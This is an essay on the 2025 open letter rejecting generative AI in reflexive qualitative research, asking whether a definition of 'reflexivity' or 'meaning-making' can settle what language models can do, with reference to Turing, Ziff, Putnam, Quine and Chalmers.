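# Reflexivity and Meaning in Language Models: Can a Definition Settle What Generative Systems Can Do?

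## The argument that language models cannot be reflexive

Reflexivity, as qualitative researchers use the word, means examining how one's own position, assumptions and choices shape what one finds, and acting on the result. For instance, a researcher who grew up poor and now studies poverty might ask how that history affects what she notices and misses in an interview. In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) could ever do this. The most prominent denial came from Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter to the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* in the name of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries.

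Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine wrote the letter, which the journal accepted in November 2025 and put online on 31 December. Braun and Clarke created reflexive thematic analysis, the method at the centre of the dispute. Their founding paper has nearly 300,000 citations, according to *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026), a hostile reply by the head of a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research.

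The signatories give three grounds, which *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) summarises for software engineers. The first is that generative AI cannot be reflexive, because it produces its output with statistical algorithms and so cannot make meaning. The second is that qualitative research is a distinctly human practice, which people carry out with or about other people to understand them. The third is that the companies behind the technology do harm, above all to the environment and to workers in the Global South.

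### What the signatories reject

Qualitative data include interview transcripts, images and recordings, and researchers collect them mostly to learn about people's lived experience. The time needed to read this material used to limit the size of a study. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026) opens with a study that escaped this limit. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, announced that an AI interviewer had collected responses from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages. At an hour per interview, one person reading full time would need about forty years to read them all.

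Thematic analysis is a common way to work through such material. The researcher labels passages of text ("codes" them) and then organises the codes into themes, which are patterns of meaning across the whole dataset. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* reports Braun and Clarke's complaint that many studies offer "topic summaries" such as "ease of use" instead of themes. They suggest treating a label as only a topic if the researcher could have written it before looking at the data.

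De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, takes an example from a 2020 interview study about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. One speaker said that their mother had been at one end of the scale and they were at the other, and that there should have been some kind of middle. The researchers filed the remark under "lack of parenting model", inside a larger theme about the impact of trauma. The speaker used neither phrase. Somebody had to judge that the remark meant this, coming from a person in that situation. This kind of interpretation, made from the interpreter's own standpoint, is what "meaning-making" refers to in the letter, or at least the plainest case of it.

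Braun and Clarke divide the work into six phases. *Australian podiatrists' understanding and current practices of reablement for older people*, a study that used the method, names them. The researcher becomes familiar with the transcripts, labels passages, groups the labels into candidate themes, checks and revises those themes against the transcripts, defines and names each theme, and writes up the analysis. The phases are recursive, so a researcher who has trouble naming a theme may go back to coding.

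Thematic analysis is a family of methods, as Braun and Clarke (2024) repeatedly remind colleagues in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, and researchers in its different branches disagree about what to do with the analyst's own perspective. The usual names for the two camps come from Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine, a co-author of the letter. "Small q" research aims for objectivity. Two people may code the same transcripts separately and calculate how often they agree, and they treat disagreement as a sign of bias or error. "Big Q" research treats the analyst's subjectivity as a resource, so a second reader who interprets a passage differently has not made a mistake. Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, put that subjectivity at the core of the method. *A patient's perspective on care decisions* quotes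 a comparison with sculpture, in which the finished piece comes from an interaction between the sculptor, the sculptor's skills and the block of marble.

The letter is about Big Q. In its abstract, the signatories object to using generative AI in "analytic approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis" because, they argue, such approaches need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher" and using AI in them is "not methodologically congruent". A study is congruent when its question, method, findings and underlying philosophy fit together. These researchers consider incongruence a serious charge, but it does not automatically discredit a study. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* also accepts work that is "*knowingly* incongruent". The signatories grant that software can automate content analysis based on counting words, and they have no methodological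 objection to a hospital using a model to sort ten thousand complaints by topic.

Within that boundary, the signatories reject AI entirely. Goh quotes their phrase "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", and they include initial coding, which a newcomer might take for clerical work. Critics have sometimes missed the boundary, partly because the letter also contains the sentence "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", with no mention of Big Q. De Paoli reads that sentence as a claim about the whole field. But a reader who commented under Goh's article accused him of fighting a "straw woman", and the abstract supports the commenter's point that the signatories never tell people to keep AI out of qualitative research altogether.

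### How a language model produces text

The objection about meaning depends on a description of generative AI, quoted by De Paoli, as "simulated intelligence only, based on statistical predictive algorithms".

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. It then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with real text. If the next word in a document is "middle" and the network gave it a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the network gave it one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of internal weights to make the penalty slightly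 smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, argue briefly that chatbots do not understand the data they handle because they calculate the probability of each word to guess the next ones. Many critics argue the same way. But this describes a model after only its first round of training, and few people use such a model. Developers then train it on examples of instructions followed well and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often ones with answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The probabilities then reflect what worked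 in training, rather than estimating how a document on the internet would continue.

The systems of late 2026 also write out intermediate reasoning at length before they answer. They search files, run code, and reread and revise their drafts over many steps. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that "generative AI" covers a varied set of models, many of them open and small enough for scholars to run and configure themselves.

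None of this establishes that any language model makes meaning, since a system could revise a draft ten times without having a standpoint from which to interpret anything. But "statistical prediction" correctly describes the form of the output and the first stage of training, and leaves open what the computation in between amounts to. Concluding that language models "cannot make meaning" therefore requires a further premise, which the letter's critics have mostly tried to find.

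### The argument in steps

The reasoning about meaning is short enough to number:

1. Reflexivity requires making meaning.
2. Language models cannot make meaning.
3. So language models cannot be reflexive.

This is the argument from meaning, and it is valid. To reject its conclusion, a critic has to argue that reflexivity doesn't require making meaning, that models can make meaning, or that the two premises use "making meaning" in different senses.

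The letter supports its premise that models cannot make meaning in two different ways, which readers tend to conflate. The first is that models work by statistical prediction, and nothing that works that way makes meaning. A machine built on some other principle might escape this objection, and the argument still needs an explanation of why statistical prediction rules out meaning. The second is that only humans can make meaning. De Paoli quotes the signatories as holding that "only a human can undertake reflexive qualitative analytical work", and Goh reconstructs the case the same way: meaning-making is uniquely human, AI is not human, and so AI has no legitimate part in the research. This argument excludes every machine, however it works. It would also exclude an alien ethnographer who had lived among humans for thirty years, which is an odd result for a claim about the ability to interpret.

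A language model's inability to be reflexive does not by itself justify banning it from every phase of reflexive research, because researchers already use tools that are not reflexive. The podiatry study and the study of care decisions both used reflexive thematic analysis, and the researchers in both managed their data in NVivo, a program for storing and sorting coded text. The signatories would presumably answer that NVivo does not generate interpretations of a passage, whereas a language model asked for codes does. This seems a good answer, but it makes the ban depend on what task the researcher gives the model. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) is one of the replies that argue for critical use on that basis.

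The other two grounds do not depend on the argument from meaning. Even if a future model could interpret an interview as well as Braun or Clarke, a community of researchers could still hold that people should be understood by other people, much as chess federations bar engines from the world championship though the engines play better. That position is about who ought to do the work, so no discovery about machines refutes it. It may be the signatories' strongest argument, and it deserves separate treatment as a claim about the rules of a practice.

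The objection from harm is independent in a different way. The electricity a data centre uses, and the distress of the workers who filter toxic content for low pay, are the same whether or not the resulting model makes meaning, and whether it is doing Big Q research or counting words. Anyone who rejects AI on this ground alone therefore has no obvious reason to reject it only for reflexive methods. The signatories call this objection "more concerned with ethical objections rather than a methodological concern", yet interconnected with the other two, in a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes with approval in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. The objections are connected because how much the harm counts against using a model depends partly on what the model can do. If models are useless for reflexive work, even a modest harm is enough reason not to use them for it.

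### De Paoli's charge

Stefano De Paoli, a researcher at Abertay University in Scotland who has published procedures for thematic analysis with language models, sorts recent rejections of AI in qualitative analysis by type. One is empirical and based on a test in which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot did badly. Two are epistemic, one warning against enthusiasts' misplaced trust and the other against the systems' opacity. He labels the letter "metaphysical" and thinks it is not about method at all. He summarizes its argument as "Only humans can truly think, therefore a machine cannot do the analysis".

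De Paoli models his argument on Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a practical test. He goes through Turing's list of objections and finds most of them repeated in the new debate. When the signatories write that generative AI lacks any understanding of the world, he replies that they have mistaken an empirical question (how good is the output, given clear input?) for a statement about what kind of thing the machine is. When they write that only a human can do the work, he classes this with the old claims that a machine will never do X, which rest on intuition rather than evidence. He thinks both objections assume, as Descartes did, a thinking substance that people have and machines lack, and he calls the distinction between human minds and machine artefacts "a metaphysical prejudice".

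Part of this is right, as a comparison with Couto Teixeira and colleagues shows. They also reject generative AI for qualitative work, but their objections are about method. They report that most published studies leave out essentials such as the model, its settings and the prompts, that companies keep their training data secret, and that there are no shared standards for checking the output. They conclude that AI "in its current opaque form" cannot meet the criteria of good qualitative research. An open model, full documentation and an agreed way of verifying results would answer these objections, at least in part. Nothing similar would answer the argument from meaning, and the signatories name no improvement in a model that would change their verdict.

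The part about Descartes is much weaker. A person can believe that interpretation takes a body, a life history and a stake in what happens to other people without believing in a separate mental substance, and many qualitative researchers do. De Paoli's summary also misstates the signatories' claim, since "think" is Turing's term and the letter's terms are meaning and reflexivity. And an objection can be both metaphysical and methodological. The objection in the abstract is that using AI does not fit the assumptions of a particular method, which is a common subject of debate among methodologists. De Paoli grants that philosophical assumptions "can and should underpin methods".

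De Paoli also does not refute the argument. He writes that the relevant question is how the researcher and model behave in combination, and whether their results come close enough to a human analyst's, rather than whether language models can deliver reflexivity. That may well be a better question, but asking it does not show that the old one had the wrong answer. A signatory could accept every result he reports and still hold both premises. The two sides also mean different things by "reflexivity". De Paoli counts it as reflexivity when he explains why he set a model's temperature (the setting that controls how much its output varies) to zero. Disclosing a choice like that is only a small part of what Big Q researchers ask for.

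### A finding or a definition

The dispute keeps stalling over whether the claim about meaning is conceptual or empirical, as a short exchange in *Times Higher Education* shows. Goh calls the letter's claim "ontological", a claim about what meaning is and who can make it, and objects that it contradicts what researchers are finding in practice. He cites a study of 371 classroom transcripts in which AI and expert analysts agreed 96 per cent of the time. A reader replied that the argument seemed to be "a conceptual one rather than an empirical one". If the reader is right, even 100 per cent agreement would not count against the letter's claim. A second problem with the figure is that agreement between coders is a small-q measure of quality. Goh thinks AI can provoke reflexivity in the people who use it, but he does not claim that the AI made meaning. The signatories could therefore grant his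 view without giving up a premise.

The texts leave it unclear whether "language models cannot make meaning" is a research finding or a consequence of how the words are defined. The appeal to statistical algorithms sounds like a finding about how a machine works. So does the Copilot test in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025). The letter's lead author also led that study, and by De Paoli's account its results included the lack of reflexivity in the output. A researcher who thought the claim true by definition would have had little reason to test it, except perhaps to persuade others. But "only a human can" sounds like a definition, and so does a verdict that covers every model, at any date, in every phase of the work.

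Whether the premise is a finding or a definition matters because the two need different support. If it is a finding, it needs an account of meaning-making that does not already mention being human, and a description of what a model would have to do to count. It would also need to be checked again as systems change, since the Copilot output came from one product in September 2024. If it is a definition, it needs no checking and no new model can threaten it, but it only reports how the signatories use a word. It gives no reason to expect that a model given the remark about the mother at one end of the scale would fail to see that the speaker had never had anyone to learn parenting from. Whether it would fail is a question about capability, meaning what a system can be shown to do under stated conditions, and answering it requires giving the model the transcript. The argument from meaning is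 persuasive largely because readers can combine the certainty of a definition with what a finding would tell them about machines, but no single reading of the premise provides both.

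## What a claim can establish when it is true by definition

A definitional claim is true because of what its words mean, so people can know it without observing anything. "No bachelor is married" is the usual example. If "language models cannot be reflexive" is a claim like this, its worth depends on the definition behind it, and people define words for several different purposes.

### Kinds of definition

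Some definitions report usage. A dictionary might record that grammarians call pronouns such as "herself" reflexive, and that qualitative researchers call people reflexive when they examine how they influence their own findings. A survey of speakers would show whether such a report is wrong. If the 419 signatories mean only that researchers in their field reserve the word for people, they may well be right, but that is a fact about how researchers use the word. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) refused to use the normal meanings of words to settle whether machines think, because that would mean answering the question with a Gallup poll.

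A stipulation states how a speaker will use a word. A team that builds tests for AI systems might write, "We call an output reflexive if it names at least one assumption behind its own codes." Nobody can refute this definition, but it provides no information about a model until someone examines some outputs. *Can machines think*, an early reply to Turing, likewise proposes using "robot" for devices that simulate people's outward behaviour without "duplicating our internal behaviour". The label is useful, but it doesn't establish whether any particular device is a robot in this sense.

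In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described a less innocent kind, persuasive definition. The speaker changes what a word describes but keeps the praise or blame attached to it, so that people's approval moves to something new. The words "true" and "real" are common signs of it. Stevenson imagined a community that admires wide reading as "culture", until someone announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. A researcher could say that real reflexivity is the discomfort of recognising yourself in a participant's story, and a software vendor could say that it is a complete audit trail. De Paoli comes close to the vendor's version. He calls his reuse of Python scripts he already knows "my own reflexivity", although researchers who admire reflexivity did not come to admire it because of scripts. When the model briefly explains why it merged two codes, he counts that as a possible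 component of "reflexivity of the artificial system".

In his 1950 book on probability, Rudolf Carnap called the last kind "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. He judged the replacement by whether it is similar enough to the old concept, exact, simple and, above all, fruitful, meaning that people can state useful generalisations with it. Zoologists did this to "fish", which in ordinary speech once covered whales. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and the zoologists can agree about the whale's features and disagree only about what "fish" means.

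One possible explication of "reflexive" is that an analyst is reflexive about an assumption if the analyst can state it, can identify the codes that depend on it, and recodes the affected passages when there is good reason to drop it. This applies to both people and programs, and we could test either against it. Braun and Clarke might well reject it for leaving out the analyst's life and social position. They could fairly object that it differs too much from their concept of reflexivity, but this would not show that the explication is false, since explications are only more or less useful.

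Jowsey and colleagues don't say which kind of definition they are offering, but their abstract begins "We hold the position that", which sounds more like a declaration than a report of how people use the word. Braun and Clarke can reasonably say what belongs to reflexive thematic analysis, since they invented and named the method, but they don't have similar authority over the word "reflexive".

### The dispute about robots

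Philosophers debated much the same use of definitions in the 1950s, when the question was whether robots could think or feel. MacKay (1953), in *From Mechanism to Mind*, noticed that the word "machine" could settle the question in advance, because it had come to mean a servile mechanism which, "more or less by definition", could not form purposes of its own. He used "artefact" instead to avoid begging the question.

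Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* came out in the same year. In §360 he imagines someone exclaiming that a machine surely cannot think, asks whether this is an empirical statement, and answers no. He says that people say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, though he adds that they also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. He advises the reader to look at the word "think" as a tool. He does not specify how like a human being something must be, or in which respects, which leaves open whether a machine could qualify. The passage seems to describe how people use a word, and it is hard to derive a limit on engineering from it.

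In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), Paul Ziff argued that robots are "mechanisms, not organisms, not living creatures", and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. He wrote that a robot could be broken down but not dead. He made the same claim about reasoning and intending, arguing that robots may calculate without literally reasoning and take things without literally borrowing them. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, classes this thesis as semantic rather than empirical. Ziff writes as if it were a rule of English that only living things can be said to "feel tired", so no improvement in robots could change his conclusion. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, observes that the argument depends on no particular technological premise, so later progress in AI has not refuted it.

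J. J. C. Smart replied within months in *Professor Ziff on robots* (1959). He argued that if Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts that God made to a design, yet nobody would conclude that they felt nothing. Smart also pointed to machines that could build copies of themselves, with small variations on which natural selection could act. It is unclear why a descendant of such a machine should not count as living. Ziff's contrast between robots and living things had seemed to follow from the definitions of the words, but Smart's cases show that those definitions settled little.

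Hilary Putnam gives the fullest treatment in *Robots* (1964). He imagines a robot called Oscar who runs on electronic switches but is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the best psychological account of his behaviour uses the same states and laws as the best account of ours. The usual arguments that Oscar is not conscious rely on the facts that he is an artefact and that his behaviour is determined. Putnam replies that people could turn out to share both properties. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had built us and anticipated everything we say, those arguments would prove that we are not conscious either.

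Putnam then considers an argument Ziff made to him in conversation, that only living things are conscious and that structure rather than behaviour determines what is alive. If a flower in the garden turns out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, the gardener says "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". Putnam responds by imagining an android made of soft, protoplasm-like material, with the same psychology as Oscar and the same degree of programming. On Ziff's account, English speakers may have to call this android conscious and the hard-bodied Oscar a mere machine because of what "alive" means. Putnam doubts that many speakers think the word's meaning includes such a rule.

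He adds that nobody can imagine a married bachelor, whereas anyone can imagine a robot in love, so "Oscar is alive" may be false but is not a contradiction. This argument is weaker than he makes it sound, because people also seem able to imagine squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. Still, it rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a sentence contradicts itself, since they ought to be able to derive the contradiction. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, makes a similar complaint about philosophers who say that "pain is a brain state" breaks a rule of English.

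For his own answer, Putnam imagines that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he writes as ROBOTS, and that robot philosophers wonder whether ROBOTS are conscious. These philosophers already have the full physical and psychological description of a ROBOT, so Putnam thinks they have nothing left to find out and only have to choose whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow members of their linguistic community. He thinks people are in the same position towards Oscar. The question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and until people decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He prefers to extend the concept of consciousness to robots, because discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts seems to him no better than discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, commenting on the paper at the same symposium, found him "too ready to give robots the vote".

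Neither side can easily apply Putnam's case to language models. Putnam stipulates that Oscar has our psychology, and the decision comes only after all the facts are known. Nobody has shown that a language model is psychologically isomorphic to a qualitative researcher, so much about it remains to be discovered before the only question left is which words to use.

### Whether anything is true by definition

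Putnam's comparison with the married bachelor assumes that some sentences are true purely because of what they mean. Philosophers call these analytic, and call sentences synthetic when their truth also depends on how the world is. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He accepted that "No unmarried man is married" stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. But "No bachelor is married" reduces to that sentence only if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", and Quine asked what makes two expressions synonyms. We can't answer by citing a dictionary, because lexicographers only report synonyms that already exist. It also isn't enough that we can replace one expression with the other without making a true sentence false. Every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are interchangeable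 in many sentences, though they differ in meaning. We could require that the swap also preserve truth after the word "necessarily". But Quine argued that we can't understand "necessarily" in the required sense unless we already understand "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

Quine also argued that experience tests beliefs only in large groups. A scientist with an awkward result can keep any one sentence by changing enough others, and can also give up any sentence. He made an exception for a new symbol that someone explicitly introduces as an abbreviation. "Reflexive" doesn't qualify, because people used the word long before anyone applied it to language models.

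H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956) that people agree on how to classify new sentences as analytic or synthetic, which would be strange if there were no distinction. In their example, someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types. Listeners disbelieve him, but might change their minds if they heard the child explain it. If he says instead that the child is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, they don't understand what he is saying. Grice and Strawson also thought Quine asked too much by requiring a definition from outside the circle of related terms, since few useful terms could meet that standard.

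Their comparison suggests a rough test, by which "This model is reflexive" seems closer to the remark about Russell. The signatories contradict people who say it, and they could hardly do so without some idea of what those people meant.

Putnam raised a different problem for definitional truths in "It Ain't Necessarily So" (1962). He imagined discovering that all the cats there have ever been were robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought people would then say that cats had turned out not to be animals, rather than that there had never been any cats. On his view, people use "cat" for those things, whatever they are, and believe that they are animals. Jerrold Katz and others held instead that the discovery would show that cats never existed. But if competent speakers can disagree about this case, "cats are animals" does not have the same status as "bachelors are unmarried", even though both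 seem true by definition.

We can imagine a similar case for reflexivity. An admired ethnographer dies, and the pathologist discovers that she was a machine. Methods teachers hand out her field diaries every year as examples of reflexive writing. Some of her colleagues would say that she had fooled them, and others that at least one machine had been reflexive all along. If a fair number took the second view, then being human is something researchers have always believed about reflexive analysts (with good reason, as there were no other candidates) and not part of what the word means. It is hard to guess which view the signatories would take.

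In *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, Chalmers thinks that a kind of conceptual analysis survives the twentieth-century attacks, but that its philosophical importance is limited. The difficulty for the argument from meaning arises even if Quine is wrong and some claims, including this one, are true by definition.

### The dilemma

A word used in a functional sense applies to anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of. "Pump", for example, covers both a heart and a machine in a cellar. A word used in a constitutive sense, such as "widow", applies only to a certain kind of being or within a certain practice.

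In the functional sense, something is reflexive if it examines its own part in what it finds and acts on the result. In the constitutive sense, it must also be human. Everyone agrees that a language model is not human.

1. Someone who says that m is not reflexive means either that J(m) is false, or that J(m) and H(m) are not both true.
2. Suppose she means that J(m) is false. This does not follow from m's not being human, because J does not mention humans. She needs evidence about m, or an argument that nothing built like m could do the job.
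3. Suppose she means that J(m) and H(m) are not both true. This follows at once from m's not being human, and no evidence could threaten it.
4. But it would follow just the same if m did the job brilliantly, or badly, or not at all. So it gives no reason to expect any one of these.

The same steps work if H(x) means "x takes part in a human research practice". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared the question of whether machines can think to the question of whether submarines can swim. Most English speakers say that submarines can't swim, but they don't infer that submarines can't cross the Atlantic. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a similar point about robots that talk. Anyone can define "means what it says" to require feelings, but that definition does not settle what gives the robot's words their meanings.

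The dilemma is easy to miss in the argument from meaning because "making meaning" also has both senses. "Language models cannot make meaning" is easiest to defend in the constitutive sense, in which only humans do it. "Reflexivity requires making meaning" is most plausible in the functional sense, because an analyst who can't work out what a remark means to the speaker is unlikely to notice how her own assumptions affected her reading of it. If each premise is accepted in its easier sense, the two are about different things and no conclusion follows. The argument is valid if "making meaning" keeps the same sense throughout. But in the constitutive sense, the premise about reflexivity already restricts it to humans, and in the functional sense, somebody has to show that models can't do the interpreting.

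De Paoli quotes the Copilot study's claim that generative AI systems "lack the human capacity to interpret latent codes or uncover deeper meanings". This could mean a capacity that humans are known to have and Copilot may lack (the functional reading), or one that by definition only humans can have (the constitutive reading). De Paoli objects that such claims rest on intuition, which is a good objection to the functional reading but doesn't count against the constitutive one.

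The letter's signatories say in the abstract that approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis are "human research practices", and that "therefore" generative AI does not fit them. If the practice is human by definition, then coding done by a model is not an instance of it, but it doesn't follow that the codes will be shallow or that readers of the study will learn less about the people in it.

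In a 1959 lecture on punishment, H. L. A. Hart gave the name "definitional stop" to the tactic of answering a question with a definition. Some philosophers hold that deterrence justifies punishment, and their critics ask why the state shouldn't then punish an innocent person whenever this would deter enough crime. One answer was that harming the innocent would not be "punishment", since punishment is by definition for an offence. Hart objected that this answer prevents people from discussing why anyone should prefer a system that spares the innocent. A colleague uses the same tactic when a researcher asks whether her analysis would improve if a model challenged her codes, and he replies that whatever the model does, it won't be reflexivity.

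### Banning the word

Chalmers has a method for finding out how much of a dispute is about a word. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once they separate these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

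For harder cases, Chalmers recommends the "method of elimination". The parties stop using the disputed term and its near-synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about whose resolution would at least partly resolve the original dispute. Finding one shows that the dispute was not wholly verbal, but if they can't find one, it probably was.

The remark about the mother at one end of the scale is a good test case. De Paoli gave the interviews from that study, one transcript at a time, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old in December 2025. The model picked out the same remark as worth quoting, but filed it under "Parenting Reflection and Experience", where the human researchers had written "lack of parenting model". This is some evidence about capability, but it is mixed and comes from one label in one run. The model found the passage, but its label omits what the speaker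 had lacked, and anyone could have written a label like it before reading the interviews.

Suppose a signatory and a critic discuss this result without using the terms "reflexive" and "making meaning". Judging by the published positions, they might answer roughly as follows.

| Sentence | Signatory | Critic | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current model will also give the remark a label that it could have written beforehand. | Yes | Not with good instructions | Running the model |
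| If someone points out an assumption behind its labels, a model can find the passages that depend on it and label them better. | No | Often | Running the model and having people judge the labels blind |
| No language model grew up with a mother. | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as they agree |
| An analyst without a childhood will miss things that matter to these parents. | Yes | Perhaps | Comparing analyses, ideally with the parents' help |
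| Researchers owe these parents a human reader. | Yes | No | Moral argument |

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that the parties should declare it over. These two have no reason to do that, because they still disagree about a good deal after the ban.

But it is less clear that they were disagreeing about any of this when they argued over "reflexive". Chalmers counts a smaller disagreement as part of a larger one only if settling the smaller would bring reasonable parties to agree on the larger. Suppose that next year's model labels the remark perceptively and revises its labels well whenever someone challenges it. One signatory might then concede that the model is reflexive. She was using the word in its functional sense, and she and the critic had been arguing about the first two sentences in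 the table. Another might find the model impressive but still deny that it is reflexive. For her, those sentences were never part of the dispute over the word, however much she cares about them for other reasons. Chalmers insists that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is disputing it, and the 419 signatories probably include people of both kinds.

Agreeing on what the word means would not settle whether to ban AI, either. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh endorses the signatories' concerns about meaning-making and reflexivity but denies that they justify rejecting all use of AI. She wants the debate to focus on epistemic authority and to distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led practices.

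Chalmers allows that a verbal question can be worth fighting over. What counts as murder matters in court, and some words carry praise that people want for their own side. "Reflexive" is a term of praise among qualitative researchers, and an examiner may mark a thesis on whether it is reflexive. The signatories could argue that the word should be reserved for humans, perhaps because students will otherwise hand over to generative systems the part of the work that teaches them most. This would be a respectable argument, and it could be tested because it depends on what happens to students.

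A signatory might also refuse to restate her claim without the phrase "making meaning," on the ground that the phrase is too basic to put in other words and that banning it merely prevents her from stating her view. Chalmers thinks a few terms are like this. Two people could agree on everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and still disagree on whether it is conscious, and he does not consider their disagreement verbal. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare. Whether or not meaning-making belongs among them, a signatory who makes this objection can no longer say that a definition settles the matter, because a bedrock dispute is a substantive one.

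### When a definition records a necessity

The signatories' best reply is that some definitions record how things have to be. No bachelor can be married, so there is no need to interview bachelors to check. The signatories could argue that experiments on reflexive machines are unnecessary for the same reason.

The bachelor example does little to show what models cannot do, because a man who is unmarried by definition can still marry tomorrow. He will then no longer be a bachelor. If "reflexive" works in the same way, a model may come to do everything that reflexive researchers do, and people will only need another word for what it does.

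Some truths that follow from definitions do limit what machines can do. A theorem that goes back to Turing's work of 1936 shows that no computer program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. The proof follows from the definitions of "program" and "halt", so the limit will apply to future computers too. These definitions can settle a question about capability because they describe the task without mentioning who performs it. A person following a fixed set of rules with pencil and paper would also fail at it.

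Some necessary truths also have to be discovered through investigation. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, even though chemists had to discover its composition. If reflexivity is essentially human in this way, someone still has to find evidence for that, as chemists did for water.

In another 1962 paper, "The Analytic and the Synthetic", Putnam offered an explanation of why the sentence about bachelors is so secure. People have a single criterion for calling someone a bachelor, and no important scientific law involves bachelors, so no discovery could give anyone a reason to drop the definition. He contrasted this with kinetic energy, which physicists once defined as half the mass times the square of the velocity. They revised the formula after Einstein because the concept also figured in many other laws, which mattered more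 than the definition.

"Reflexive" seems more like "kinetic energy" than "bachelor", because researchers recognise reflexivity by several signs, such as candour about mistakes, codes that change after a second look, and an account of the analyst's background that helps readers see where the themes came from. These signs tend to occur together in people, but a machine might show some without the others, and researchers would then have to work out which ones they had cared about.

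No program can solve the halting problem. To show that reflexive machines are impossible in the same way, a signatory would have to describe reflexivity in terms that her critics accept, without mentioning humans, and then derive from the way models work that they can't have it. Long attempts something like this for minds in general. He agrees with Ziff that only living things have minds, but he argues for this instead of relying on English usage. On his account, behaviour expresses a psychology because it grows out of needs and interests that living creatures develop naturally, and a robot has no interests beyond those of its designers.

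One could make a parallel argument that language models cannot be reflexive, because reflexivity means examining one's own standpoint, having a standpoint requires that something matter to one, and nothing matters to a language model. A critic could dispute every step, for example by arguing that a model's training gives it a slant worth examining whether or not it cares about anything, or by asking how anyone knows that nothing matters to it. Anyone defending the argument would then need reasons and evidence about standpoints and models, which the definition of "reflexive" cannot provide.

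## What reflexivity is, and whether it requires meaning

The argument from meaning assumes that reflexivity requires making meaning. Whether it does depends on the kind of reflexivity. Qualitative researchers use the word for examining their own influence on a study, while social theorists use it for a person's ability to think about herself at all. An engineer using the word loosely might apply it to any program that checks its own output. "Meaning" is just as variable and can refer to what words express, what an event signifies to somebody, or how much something matters.

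### Examining one's own influence

Hurst's textbook chapter *Reflexivity* takes its definition from the social researcher Janet Heaton, who described reflexivity as "the self-examination of how research findings were produced", particularly the researcher's part in producing them. Joy and colleagues similarly describe it as acknowledging the researcher's role, and they want a "thoughtful, situated researcher" to do the work.

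One of Hurst's examples comes from Hugo Ceron-Anaya's study of elite golfers. A club member talked amiably with Ceron-Anaya until near the end of the interview, when he realised that Ceron-Anaya usually travelled around the city by public transport. The member stayed polite but stopped elaborating on his answers. Ceron-Anaya, whose background was between middle and lower middle class, concluded that his class origins had limited what some golfers would tell him.

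This case supports the premise. The interviewer influenced the answers because taking the bus signified something to the golfer, and nobody could trace that influence without working out what the bus ride signified to a man in his position. A log of answer lengths would have shown that the answers got shorter, but not why. Much of a researcher's influence works like this, since people respond to what they take an interviewer to be. Examining that influence requires meaning-making, in the sense of interpreting what things signify to people in their situation. This reason for accepting the premise applies to any analyst, human or not.

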